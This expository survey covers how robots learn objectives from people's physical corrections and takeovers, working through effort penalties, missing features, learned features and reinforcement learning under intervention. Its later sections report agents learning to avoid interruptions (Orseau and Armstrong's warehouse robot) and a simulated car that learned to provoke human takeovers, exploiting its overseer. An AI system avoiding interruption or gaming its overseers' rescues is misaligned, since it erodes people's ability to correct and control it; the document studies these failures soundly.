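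The 2025 competency study by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. It tested both levels of competence with three styles of motion: the shortest route, a route that made the goal obvious early, and a route that at first pointed to the wrong goal. Ten people saw each combination. When the motion made the goal obvious, people corrected the good robot after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path left, and the bad robot after 14.8 seconds, with 4% left. The gap was similar for the shortest route (13.5 and 14.3 seconds).

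The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and are more lenient with a bad one. Tiredness might also contribute, since people made about 47 corrections each when supervising the bad robot and about 18 when supervising the good one. Either explanation would make λ depend on the robot's record. The result is weakened, however, because the analysis treats trials by the same person as independent, which the researchers acknowledge may overstate the evidence. The averages also include unnecessary corrections, which made up about a quarter of those given to the good robot, based on the study's rates.

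The figures for missed corrections need more caution because they do not fit the count in the paper's appendix. The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the bad robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's, but the appendix counts 1,411 corrections of the bad robot. Thirty people supervised that robot for 64 trials each, and 1,440 of the 1,920 trials were heading for failure. If people had missed 11.3% of those, there would be about 1,290 corrections, including the few unnecessary ones. A miss rate of 2.8%, the figure reported for the good robot, would give about 1,410.

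Another of the paper's measures has the same problem. A miss rate of 11.3% would mean that about a quarter of the bad robot's uncorrected trials were failures, but the paper gives 4.1%. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" on both measures would make the figures roughly consistent. If the labels are the wrong way round, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted, and the concern that an arm with bad weights would receive too few pushes would lose its main evidence. The finding about unnecessary corrections, 9.8% for the good robot and 2.0% for the bad one, does not have this problem.

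### How hard people push

A robot with a fixed λ also expects people who push harder to gain something by it. The study measured this as the rank correlation between the effort of a correction and how precisely it placed the shape. The correlation was positive in all six conditions but ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18. Given the numbers of corrections, an ordinary significance test would distinguish only two of the six from zero, both for the bad robot. This is mild support for the idea that extra effort improves precision, but it is little evidence of how much people dislike the effort, which is what λ is supposed to measure.

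### When people push

If people only compared improvement with effort, the quality of the robot's path should be a good predictor of when they intervene. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested a version of this idea on 3,585 corrections. They credit the data to the 2025 study, although they report 120 participants and the earlier paper reports 60. One model received only a measure of the path's efficiency, the usual basis for modelling corrections. The other also received six features, including whether the robot was heading straight for the goal and whether it had changed direction. Both models' inputs covered the whole path up to each moment.

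Across 200 random splits of the data, the model with seven features predicted corrections better, especially when late corrections were included. Removing efficiency from that model made it worse in most comparisons, so people respond to efficiency, but not to efficiency alone. The experiment therefore counts against a simple account of when people intervene. It does not measure the penalty on effort directly, because neither model included the force people would have to apply.

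Most corrections came late. Early ones made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately. Wang, in the paper on temporal preferences, kept only corrections from the first 90% of the robot's path, which left 876. If these came from the same 3,585 corrections, about three quarters of the total fell in the last tenth of the path. Waiting made sense in that task because only the final hole mattered. If the robot should carry a mug low all the way, a late push leaves most of the path uncorrected.

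It would also teach the mug-carrying arm less, because the string-like path is harder to bend near its fixed ends. What the arm learns therefore depends on when the owner pushes as well as on how much the owner cares. Under the distance measure that Losey and colleagues use, a given force moves the path in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the path already covered. This is 0.25 at the halfway point and 0.09 at nine tenths. An owner who waited until nine tenths would have to push nearly three times as hard as at halfway to bend the path as far, and with a squared cost the penalty would be almost eight times as great.

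Timing can make up for some of this. In their 2026 timing study, Wang and colleagues tried to infer a person's goal from the first moment of contact. Adding the time of the correction improved the inference when they left out the latest corrections, but made it worse when they included them. Timing did not help once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

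Wang's approach to the same problem does not penalise human effort. It assumes that the value a person assigns to the robot's behaviour falls from one moment to the next until they step in. A model trained on that assumption predicted the time until a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for one trained on step-by-step comparisons between the corrected path and the path it replaced. Shuffling the order of the learned values worsened the predictions for five of the six models tested, which suggests that people react to how the robot's behaviour develops over time and not just to how bad it is at one moment.

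Wang also inferred people's goals much less accurately with value functions that add up weighted features, as the mug-carrying arm's reward does, than with nonlinear ones. Errors ranged from 1.57 to 2.88 for the additive functions and from 0.07 to 0.70 for the nonlinear ones. Most of the models worked about as well for people they had not been trained on. This gives some support to using one set of assumptions for everybody, though Wang did not use the learned values to control a robot.

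### Pushes that belong together

Adding up the effort of each push separately can also mislead a robot when people need several pushes to make one change. Li and Canberk give the example of a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person can hold only one arm at a time. Pulling that arm away from the water brings it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag, so the person has to adjust the other arm too. A robot that learned from the first push alone would infer that the person wanted the bag squeezed.

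Their method scores the whole sequence of corrections. It adds up the reward of the path after each correction, giving less weight to older corrections, and subtracts the total squared effort multiplied by a fixed number, γ. For each candidate set of objective weights, the robot compares this score with the best score the person could have achieved. Finding the best sequence means choosing both when and how to push, which is slow, so the robot does it in advance for a sample of candidates and stores the results.

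Unlike λ in the mug-carrying arm's rule, γ affects what the robot learns. Suppose a push carries an effort penalty of 0.3 and the only alternative is not to push. The push improves the task reward by 0.1 under one candidate objective and by 0.5 under another. Under the first, the push scores 0.2 less than not pushing. Under the second, pushing is the best choice. The robot therefore favours the second objective by a factor of about 1.2 (e^0.2). If γ were zero, pushing would be the best choice under both objectives, and this comparison would not favour either one.

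The effort cost thus lets the robot infer that the person cared enough to push. This inference depends on γ being accurate, and if people's readiness to push depends on the robot's record, a value tuned on one robot may be wrong for another. The robot also could not safely learn γ from this formula when the reward is flat, because the best sequence would then contain no pushes and every real push would lower γ, just as it lowers λ under the approximate rule.

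Both methods that Li and Canberk's robot outperformed also include an effort penalty weighted by γ. The robot's advantage is therefore evidence for linking corrections together, but it does not show how much the penalty contributed.

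## The arm that does not know which features matter

Suppose the mug holds hot coffee and the arm carries it close to its owner's chest, so she pushes it away. The arm has features for the length of its path and the height of the mug, but none for the distance to a person, so no choice of weights can express what she wants.

Her push still changes the features the arm does have. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes such a robot, which detects that the push has also changed its distance from the table and learns to move closer to it.

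In the invented example used earlier for the 2017 update rule, the straight path has length 3 and height total 6, the low path has length 3.5 and height total 2, and length has a fixed weight of −1. The owner pushes sideways but also slightly down, which lowers the height total by 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each push lowers the weight on height by 0.05. After three pushes that weight is −0.15, the straight path scores −3.9 and the low path −3.8, so the arm drops towards the table and passes just as close to her as before. She now has two things to correct. Pushing up will undo the mistake about height, but no push can teach the arm about her body. The rule that adjusts one weight at a time doesn't help, because the weight on height is the only one it could adjust.

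A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it can represent, and the space is misspecified when what the person wants lies far outside it. Tracking uncertainty about the weights θ doesn't solve the problem. Their probabilities have to add up to 1, so evidence against one wrong candidate raises the probability of the other wrong candidates.

### Effort as evidence

If the owner had wanted the mug lower, she would have pushed down. A sideways push is a wasteful way to lower a mug, and Bobu and colleagues use that waste as a sign that the robot has misread her. In reward form (their papers use costs, which reverses the signs), their model of the person is

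P(u_h | x, u_r; θ, β) ∝ exp(β(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²))

The new symbol, β, sets how closely people's pushes follow the robot's model of them. At β = 0 pushes are random, and at very high values people nearly always choose the best push. Earlier methods fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it. A low estimate means the robot's features explain the push poorly.

Ideally, the robot would keep a joint belief about θ and β. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this for full demonstrations, which a robot can study offline. The calculation is too slow for pushes on a moving arm, so the paper splits it into steps.

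The robot first bends its planned path to get the intended trajectory, as before, and computes the feature totals. It then searches for u_h*, the smallest push that would have produced the same totals, and compares the two efforts:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u_h*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push. Suppose k is 3 and λ is 1. The coffee owner pushes sideways with a strength of 2 and down with a strength of 0.5, for a squared effort of 4.25. Pushing straight down at 0.5 would have lowered the mug as much with a squared effort of 0.25. She wasted the other 4, so β̂ is 0.375. Someone who really wants the mug lower might push down at 2 and stray sideways by 0.2. That wastes 0.04, so β̂ is 37.5.

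The estimate means little until the robot has something to compare it with. Bobu and colleagues therefore collected pushes whose purpose they knew, computed β̂ for each, and fitted one curve to pushes about features the robot had and another to pushes about features it lacked. Starting from even odds, the robot uses these curves and Bayes' rule to work out the probability p that a new push concerns something it knows about. The update becomes

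new θ = old θ + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

where w lies between 0 and 1. It depends on p and on how well the change in features fits the new weights, compared with how well it fits random scatter around the planned path. If p is 1, w is also 1 and the formula reduces to the 2017 rule. If p is 0, the weights stay the same. If w were 0.1 for each of the coffee owner's pushes, it would take 26 of them, not three, to send the arm down to the table.

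Effort therefore plays a different role here than in a penalty. This rule makes the robot learn less when a push takes more effort than the feature change required, whereas under the 2017 rule a harder push always changes the weights more. The value of λ hardly matters, because it rescales every β̂ by the same factor, including those used to fit the curves, and the 2018 version of the formula leaves it out.

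The robot still does not rely on being pushed. In the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues have it plan for an expected human input, which they say will typically be zero if the robot is trying to do the task without active intervention. They also suggest that the right response to a push the robot cannot explain well depends on the setting. In a shared task, such as carrying something together, the robot might stop and ask what the person meant. A robot that assists someone nearby might dismiss the push and continue.

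If the arm dismisses the coffee owner's push, it yields while she pushes and springs back when she lets go, as it would under plain impedance control. This protects what the arm has already learned about height, but the arm still carries hot coffee past her chest when she isn't pushing it.

### Testing the estimate

Bobu and colleagues first checked whether wasted effort distinguishes pushes about features the robot has from pushes about features it lacks. Twelve people each corrected the distance from the table, the distance from the person or the cup angle of a seven-joint JACO arm, which followed a fixed path and did not learn from the corrections. The researchers then computed what β̂ would have been if the robot's model had included various subsets of these features. It was significantly higher when the model included the relevant feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes about missing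 features still noticeably changed the values of the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things people did not intend to teach it.

Another twelve people then corrected an arm that learned as it moved. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person worked with both a robot that used the 2017 rule and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

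When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), measured as the gap between the feature totals of the ideal path and the path taken. It also reduced the total distance the weights moved during learning (p = 0.0025), so they fluctuated less. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046, although the reported degrees of freedom would give about 0.02). They did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task, which makes sense because it still had no way to represent what they wanted.

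Participants were told to correct any unwanted changes they saw, so, as in the 2017 study, the arm's path does not show how it would have moved on its own. The smaller total change in the weights during learning is encouraging, because weights that have not drifted should leave the rest of the arm's behavior unchanged.

### A good explanation that is wrong

The robot cannot use wasted effort to detect a missing feature when the most direct way to change that feature is also the most direct way to change a known one. If a laptop sits between the coffee owner and the arm, pushing the arm away from her body also pushes it away from the laptop. No effort is wasted, so β̂ is high, and a robot with a feature for distance from the laptop learns with high confidence to avoid it.

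Bobu and colleagues found this problem in demonstrations. They asked twelve people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot's model included only efficiency, the table and the laptop. From one starting position, the robot correctly lost confidence in every explanation. From another, some people's paths also stayed far from the laptop, and for one such path the robot was highly confident that the person was avoiding the laptop. The other people took the shortest route that avoided their bodies, regardless of the laptop, which was evidence against that explanation. With all twelve demonstrations, the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation was lower than in a case where the explanation was true.

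The opposite error also occurred when the same researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature adds up the distance to the table along the whole path, so the best path under this measure drops at once and stays low. Most people lowered the cup smoothly and gradually, so their movements looked like poor attempts, although the robot had exactly the right feature. The robot needed several demonstrations to identify that feature clearly.

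Adding features does not make the test easier. Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot with a richer hypothesis space can explain almost any single input fairly well, so it may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. It would need much more human input to find that no single explanation fits all of it.

### Teaching the missing feature

Once a robot has detected a gap, it can ask the person to fill it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, FERL, in which the robot requests feature traces when its confidence falls below a threshold. The person gives a trace by guiding the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. The coffee owner would start with the mug right in front of her chest and guide it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat this in other directions.

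A small neural network learns from these traces to assign each state s a feature value φ(s) between 0 and 1. It trains on pairs of states, using a standard model of noisy comparisons:

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the probability that the feature is stronger in s than in s′. Training reduces the loss

L = −Σ [y log P(s > s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(s > s′))]

where y is 1 if s came earlier in the trace and 0 if it came later. Suppose the network gives the mug a value of 0.9 near the owner's chest and 0.2 at arm's length. The model puts the probability of the correct order at 0.67, for a loss of 0.40. With the two values swapped, the loss would be 1.10, and training would push them back towards the right order.

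The ordering alone would allow one trace to run from 1 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 0. FERL therefore also pairs the starts of different traces, and their ends, and labels each pair y = 0.5 so that training brings their values closer together. A few traces produce a lot of training data. Ten traces of 39 states, the average length, give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of starts or ends.

The new feature starts with a weight of zero in the reward. The robot then returns to the push it could not explain and applies the one-weight rule to the new feature. The arm finally learns from the coffee owner's push how much her body matters, and it replans.

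### How well the taught features work

Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach the JACO arm six features, including distance from a laptop, keeping a cup upright and staying away from a person, especially from the space in front of them. They recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest, then trained networks on different numbers of these traces. They tested the networks on 10,000 states drawn from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. The networks' errors were well below those of untrained networks (F(1,113) = 372.01, p < 0.0001) and generally fell as the number of traces grew. For the hardest feature, which penalized passing between two objects, the networks learned roughly the right shape but missed the fine detail.

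They then compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learns the whole reward from demonstrations. Each method already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third. FERL's reward was closer to the true one (F(1,595) = 335.53, p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more states than FERL's traces.

The most useful test of autonomous performance compared the paths each reward produced. After ten traces or ten demonstrations, the researchers planned paths between 100 random pairs of starts and goals and scored them with the true reward. FERL's paths scored higher (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001). These paths involve no human force and cover more than the single start and goal used to judge the 2017 and 2018 learning rules, but they are only calculated.

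Another twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three of the features in a simulator because the pandemic prevented work with the real arm. They dragged a virtual arm with a cursor and gave ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). Rewards built from them also beat the demonstration method, even though that method used expert data from the physical robot. But the researchers told these people which features to teach. Someone who pushes an arm because its movement feels uncomfortable may not know which states to start and finish a trace in.

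A longer paper on the method, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a version in which the person starts by teaching each feature through traces, without first pushing the robot. The person then gives demonstrations, from which the robot learns how to combine the features.

### What a feature takes as input

FERL's network takes in the positions of the arm's joints and of nearby objects, and the orientation of the gripper. It does not take human force as an input, although a person's hand moves the arm throughout every physical trace. The planner can therefore compute φ at any point on a candidate path, whether or not a person will be present.

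A feature that also took u_h as input would be harder to use. Suppose people grip the arm firmly at the start of a trace and relax as they finish. A network given the force could learn to order the states by grip strength alone and still fit every pair within a trace. When the arm works alone, the force is zero everywhere, so this feature has the same value on every path and gives the planner no reason to keep coffee away from the owner. If she put her hand back on the arm, the feature would seem to work again. The learned feature would depend on intervention, which could lead to bad plans even if the planner assumed no help.

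A network that takes force as an input could avoid this failure if its training data included the arm moving by itself both near the owner and far from her. Grip strength would then stop predicting the answer, and the network would have to use distance. FERL's traces contain no such examples. Leaving force out of the inputs is simpler, and the robot still uses the force of the person's original push to set the feature's weight.

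*TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) uses contact force to interpret a person's intent without making force part of the robot's objective. It estimates the force from joint torques and uses a network to classify brief pushes by intent: guide the arm, make it yield more space, slow it, stop it or switch its target. The network classifies pushes only while the system detects contact. The inferred intent then changes the robot's path, speed, safety margin or goal, and a new path or goal can remain in place after the person lets go.

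The force alone was far from enough to identify the person's intent. Given only the force's direction and size and the robot's planned speed, the network scored 0.583 out of 1 on macro-F1, an average over the five intents that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.904 when it also had information about the workspace, the possible goals, the task context and the point of contact. The pushes lasted only about half a second to two seconds. The network most often confused guiding and yielding, since people push sideways for both.

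*TATIC* has a similar missing-feature problem. The system selects the most probable of its five intents, so it gives one of those labels even to a push made for some other reason. Song and colleagues acknowledge the preset list as a limitation.

### When a learned reward follows the wrong cue

The grip-strength example is an instance of a wider problem called causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the real cause in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from a video game in which the coin to collect is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and its score will look the same until somebody moves the coin.

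Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, systematically studied the problem in rewards learned from people's choices between behaviours. Irrelevant extra features, noisy choices and an incomplete view of the state all made it worse. When they optimized a policy for a wrongly learned reward, the policy moved away from the situations in the training data and scored highly on the learned reward but poorly on the true one. An arm also leaves the situations it trained in when its human partner lets go, though not because it searched for a higher score.

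FERL learned from spurious cues even without force. The researchers began with as many as 97 inputs, many of them redundant, and the network frequently picked up accidental correlations among them. They cut the inputs to 36 but still had trouble training on positions and orientations together, so their main results use one or the other. An automatic test chose the right group in about 85% of experiments, and learning suffered when it chose the wrong one. For the feature about passing between two objects, keeping only the nine coordinates that mattered recovered fine detail that the larger network had missed. This helps only if somebody already knows which inputs matter, which is close to what the person was supposed to teach the robot.

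None of these results shows that human force itself was the misleading cue. The misleading inputs in FERL were positions and orientations, and the factors that Tien and colleagues identify are more general. The case against force-dependent features therefore rests on the mechanism and these related failures. A direct test would train two networks on the same hand-guided traces, one with force as an input and one without, and compare the paths they produce when nobody touches the arm.

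### Rewards with no preset features

Robots can also learn an objective without a list of features. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train neural networks that map the robot's state, which can include joint and object positions, directly to a reward. A person can guide the arm through a whole task, correct part of its motion, or rank several attempts, in any order.

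To learn from a demonstration or correction, the robot makes altered versions of the person's trajectory and trains the networks to score the original higher. If the coffee owner moves the mug away from her chest, the robot uses nearby paths that bring it closer as examples of what she did not choose. It does not have to decide which known feature she meant. It can also plan with the resulting reward when she is absent, because the reward depends on the state and not on her force. In simulations and a user study, Mehta and Losey found that the method learned tasks more accurately than the methods they compared it with, particularly when the task was new or unexpected.

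The ambiguity remains even when the robot has no list of features. If a cup always stands beside the laptop in the training data, a path that avoids one also avoids the other, and so do most slight variations of that path. A flexible network may learn to avoid the cup, the laptop, or the patch of table they share.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Moving one of the two objects can separate their effects. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while a person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, only the object that moved can explain why the motion became acceptable. Their system, FERRET, learns features from these edits as well as from FERL's hand-guided traces. It works in extended reality, where a person can hold a virtual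 arm over a virtual laptop without risking a real laptop.

In their test of ambiguity, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. With traces made by moving the arm, none of the networks learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them marked the area around the original positions of the laptop and cup as an area to avoid. With traces made by moving the laptop, a network that took in each object's type, attributes and position relative to the gripper learned a feature close to the correct one. Two other designs, which inferred the relations between objects, marked too wide an area, and FERL's original network could not connect the feature to the laptop.

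Those other designs did better when the preference depended on what the arm was carrying. The robot had to avoid the laptop only when it held an open cup. FERL's network has no input for whether a cup is open, so its output was the same for open and closed cups. The two designs that learned relations on their own had almost no error with a closed cup, when the arm had nothing to avoid. Training for this test used arm movements, with an equal number of "no preference" traces for the closed cup, so more varied input can help even when the person teaches by moving the arm.

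Edits to the scene also avoid the problem of grip strength, because nobody holds the arm during an edit and the robot learns from the same motion it would make alone. Edits cannot replace pushes for preferences about speed or posture, and Ngui and colleagues present them as a complement. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers made all the traces themselves, used five random seeds for each amount of data, and have not yet studied how people choose between moving the arm and moving the objects.

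In a real kitchen, moving the laptop would also help. The arm could then carry the coffee along its old path without putting the laptop at risk. But if the robot does not learn why its owner moved the laptop, she will have to move it again the next time she leaves it there.

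## Reinforcement learning when a person can take over

The robots described so far use a person's input to work out what the person wants. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward, and the robot learns by trial and error which actions bring more of it in the long run. A person who can take over the controls complicates this, because the person then causes some of what happens after the robot acts. If the robot attributes those results to its own actions, the values it learns for those actions may be accurate only while the person is there.

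### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 conference paper by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing.

If nobody intervened, carrying would be the better job, with a reward of 1 against 0.6 for sorting. With the interventions, a trip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so sorting looks better. The designer still wants boxes brought in and hasn't changed the reward for it, but a robot that has learned to expect the interventions stays inside. It would keep staying inside even after someone built a roof over the yard, until it had made enough new trips to learn that carrying was the better job again.

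This arithmetic compares one trip with one period of sorting. If walking outside took its own time step and the robot returned indoors with each box, a dry trip would average only 0.5 per step, and sorting would earn more reward even if it never rained. The calculations below avoid this problem by treating each job as a separate episode.

Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the robot treating interventions as part of its task. They want it to learn as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them, a property they call safe interruptibility. To achieve this, they model an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, as if the robot had decided to go back in empty-handed, rather than as an external event that happens to it.

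### One wet trip, two updates

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. After each step, both algorithms move the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in the action they use for "what comes next":

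Q-learning target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target = r + γ Q(s′, a_next)

Here s′ is the new state. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value there, and Sarsa uses a_next, the action that actually follows.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and each update moves the estimate halfway to its target. The robot values going outside at 0.8 and sorting at 0.6. Once outside, it values carrying a box at 1 and returning empty-handed at 0. It goes out, the rain starts, and the person brings it in, so the next action is returning empty-handed.

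Under Q-learning, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of going outside rises from 0.8 to 0.85. Under Sarsa, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the value falls to 0.4, below the value of sorting. Over many trips with a shrinking learning rate, the Q-learning estimate settles at 0.9 and the Sarsa estimate at 0.45.

Both figures are accurate, because a trip is worth 0.9 if the robot makes its own best choice at every step and 0.45 if a person brings it in half the time. A Sarsa robot that stays inside and sorts earns more if the person will always be there, but the Q-learning robot already has the right values if the person leaves. The Q-learning robot's assumption about people is close to that of the mug-carrying arm, which plans as if it were doing the task alone.

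Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In a small example from their proofs, the best behaviour is worth 2 if nobody interferes, but at most 1.75 if interruptions succeed at least half the time. An alternative that never leads to an interruption is worth 1.8. An agent that takes interruptions into account settles on the alternative, so it gets 0.2 less than it could when nobody interferes. A small change to Sarsa, which they call Safe-Sarsa, fixes this by updating with an action drawn from the robot's own policy, whether or not the robot got to carry it out.

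The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states and a robot that keeps trying every action in every state. The second assumption conflicts with interruptions, since a robot that a person brought inside every time would never learn what carrying a box is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore cap the probability that the robot complies when someone presses the button, and let the cap rise towards 1 as learning continues. A few ignored commands may be tolerable in a warehouse yard, but they would be much harder to accept from an arm holding hot coffee next to its owner.

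### Whose action goes into the record

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize the problem by adding a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual Markov decision process. It gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the robot's policy is π. In an ordinary process, this probability is π(a | s), the one the policy assigns. In a modified-action process, a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor may cause the robot to carry out a different action from the one its policy selects.

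An on-policy algorithm learns the value of the behaviour it is following, while an off-policy one can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not explain the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning, although earlier experiments had suggested it did. Sarsa has two natural extensions to modified actions, and they learn different things even though both are on-policy.

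| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Effect of modifications on what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one by current estimates | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one actually carried out | Allows for later modifications, but not for one to the current action |
| Evolution strategies | None; they compare whole policies by total reward | Allows for all modifications |

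Virtual Sarsa uses the same idea as Safe-Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa has the additional difficulty that its equations sometimes have no solution for it to converge to.

Ignoring modifications is sometimes undesirable. In one of the paper's tests, an agent crossing a grid can get a small reward by drinking a bottle of whisky, after which most of its moves are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky because they calculate values as if the agent will carry out its own choices afterwards. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. For the same reason, a robot that ignores every change to its actions will not learn to protect its motors from damage.

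Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can sometimes choose how the algorithm treats an intervention by choosing what to record. Suppose the warehouse log records that the robot attempted to carry a box and ended up indoors with nothing. The intervention then counts as part of the environment's response to carrying. Half of the attempts earn 0, so even under Q-learning the value of carrying falls to 0.5 and the value of going outside falls to 0.45, the same as under Sarsa. Q-learning ignores the intervention only if the log records that the robot returned empty-handed, as though by its own choice.

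Physical guidance needs more careful records than remote control. When somebody takes over with a joystick, their command replaces the robot's and is easy to log. If they push the arm instead, the joints receive the motor torque u_r plus the person's torque u_h. A log that contains only u_r makes the push part of the arm's apparent dynamics, and even Q-learning will then produce values that are correct only if the person keeps pushing. To exclude the push's effect from the values, the log needs the total torque, so the robot has to measure or estimate u_h. The motors must also be strong enough to supply that total, or the best action in the log will be one that the arm cannot perform alone.

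### A car that could learn to need rescuing

In the warehouse, interventions made a good action look bad, but they can also make a bad action look good if the person's role is to rescue the robot. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) addresses this problem in a simulated car. A person sits with their hands on a steering wheel while the car drives itself, and takes over when it is heading for danger. The method, HACO, gives the car no reward for making progress and no penalty for crashing, so it learns about good driving from the takeovers.

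At each step of a takeover, training lowers the estimated value of the action the car proposed and raises that of the action the person took. A further update then passes these values back to earlier states, using a next action drawn from the car's own policy, as in Virtual Sarsa.

That choice of next action is not enough to keep the person's influence out of the values in HACO, because the values also come from the person. Training directly raises the values of only those actions that people take during a rescue, so the states that lead up to a rescue can come to look promising. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the values describing a mixture of the car's behaviour and the person's. They warn that the car could learn to "deliberately abuse human intervention," for example by steering off the road whenever it is near the edge, so that the person has to take over and demonstrate.

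Their remedy is to charge the car for takeovers. Unlike the penalty on physical force in the mug-carrying arm's reward, this charge does affect what the learner does. If a_n is the car's proposed action and a_h is the person's, the cost is

C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, each a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. Suppose the car proposes (0.6, 0.8), a right turn with the throttle on. If the person takes over and does (0.8, 0.6), the penalty is 0.04. If the person does the opposite, (−0.6, −0.8), the penalty is 2. The penalty applies only at the first step of each takeover, because the action the car proposed then is the one that made the person step in. A separate value function estimates future penalties, and the policy maximizes the original values, plus a bonus for varied actions, minus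 the expected penalties.

Li and colleagues chose this formula because people react late. By the time someone grabs the wheel, the car may already be correcting itself, and a fixed penalty would then discourage the right action. The cosine makes the penalty almost zero when the car's action matches the person's.

A drawback of the formula is that it ignores the size of the actions. If the car is going straight at full throttle and the person eases off to a tenth of that, the cost is zero, although the car was going much too fast. If the person touches the brake just as lightly, the cost is 2.

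### Testing the car alone

HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for roughly 8,300 of those steps. Li and colleagues then tested the car in 50 new road scenes without a person to take over. It reached its destination in 83% of episodes, with 0.79 safety violations per episode. A human driver succeeded in 98% of episodes, with 0.16 violations per episode. The best conventional reinforcement learning method nearly matched HACO's success rate, at 82%, but needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with HACO's 30. Two methods that imitate people's corrections had success rates of 64% and 4%.

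When Li and colleagues removed the penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached a destination in testing. They conclude that it had learned to make the person take over all the time, which raised its estimated values. This demonstrates dependence on intervention very directly, since the car could have kept going as long as somebody was there to steer it back. However, the result comes from a single run, as do the results for the other versions of HACO that they tested with parts removed or changed. Even the main result comes from only three runs, each supervised by one person.

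They also tried a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover in place of the cosine. The car trained this way stayed where it started, so it never reached a destination either. It had only 0.42 safety violations per episode, so it would have ranked above the complete version of HACO on that measure alone.

### Timid robots

Li and colleagues think the car stays parked because people react late, which is also why they used the cosine. If the penalty often falls on correct actions, the car cannot learn to drive. The car may also stay parked for the simpler reason that a stationary car never needs a person to take over, and HACO gives it no reward for setting off.

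The complete version of HACO also drove timidly, though much less so, going slowly and often giving way at junctions. Li and colleagues think it learned to associate low speed with good driving because people usually slowed the car down when they took over. This explanation does not involve the penalty for takeovers. The experiments cannot show how much the penalty and the human braking each contributed, because the car trained without the penalty drove off the road, which gives little evidence of how boldly a competent car would have driven without it.

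Other methods rely even more on takeovers. VentureBeat's *new reinforcement learning method uses human cues to correct its mistakes* describes RLIF, which treats an intervention as a sign that the policy is about to go wrong and trains the robot to avoid situations that make one necessary. Its developers assume that experts are more likely to intervene after a bad action. That is reasonable on average, but in the 2025 competency study by Wang and colleagues, people gave more unnecessary corrections to a competent robot than to an incompetent one. If every takeover is penalised, a robot could therefore be penalised more often for good behaviour as it improves.

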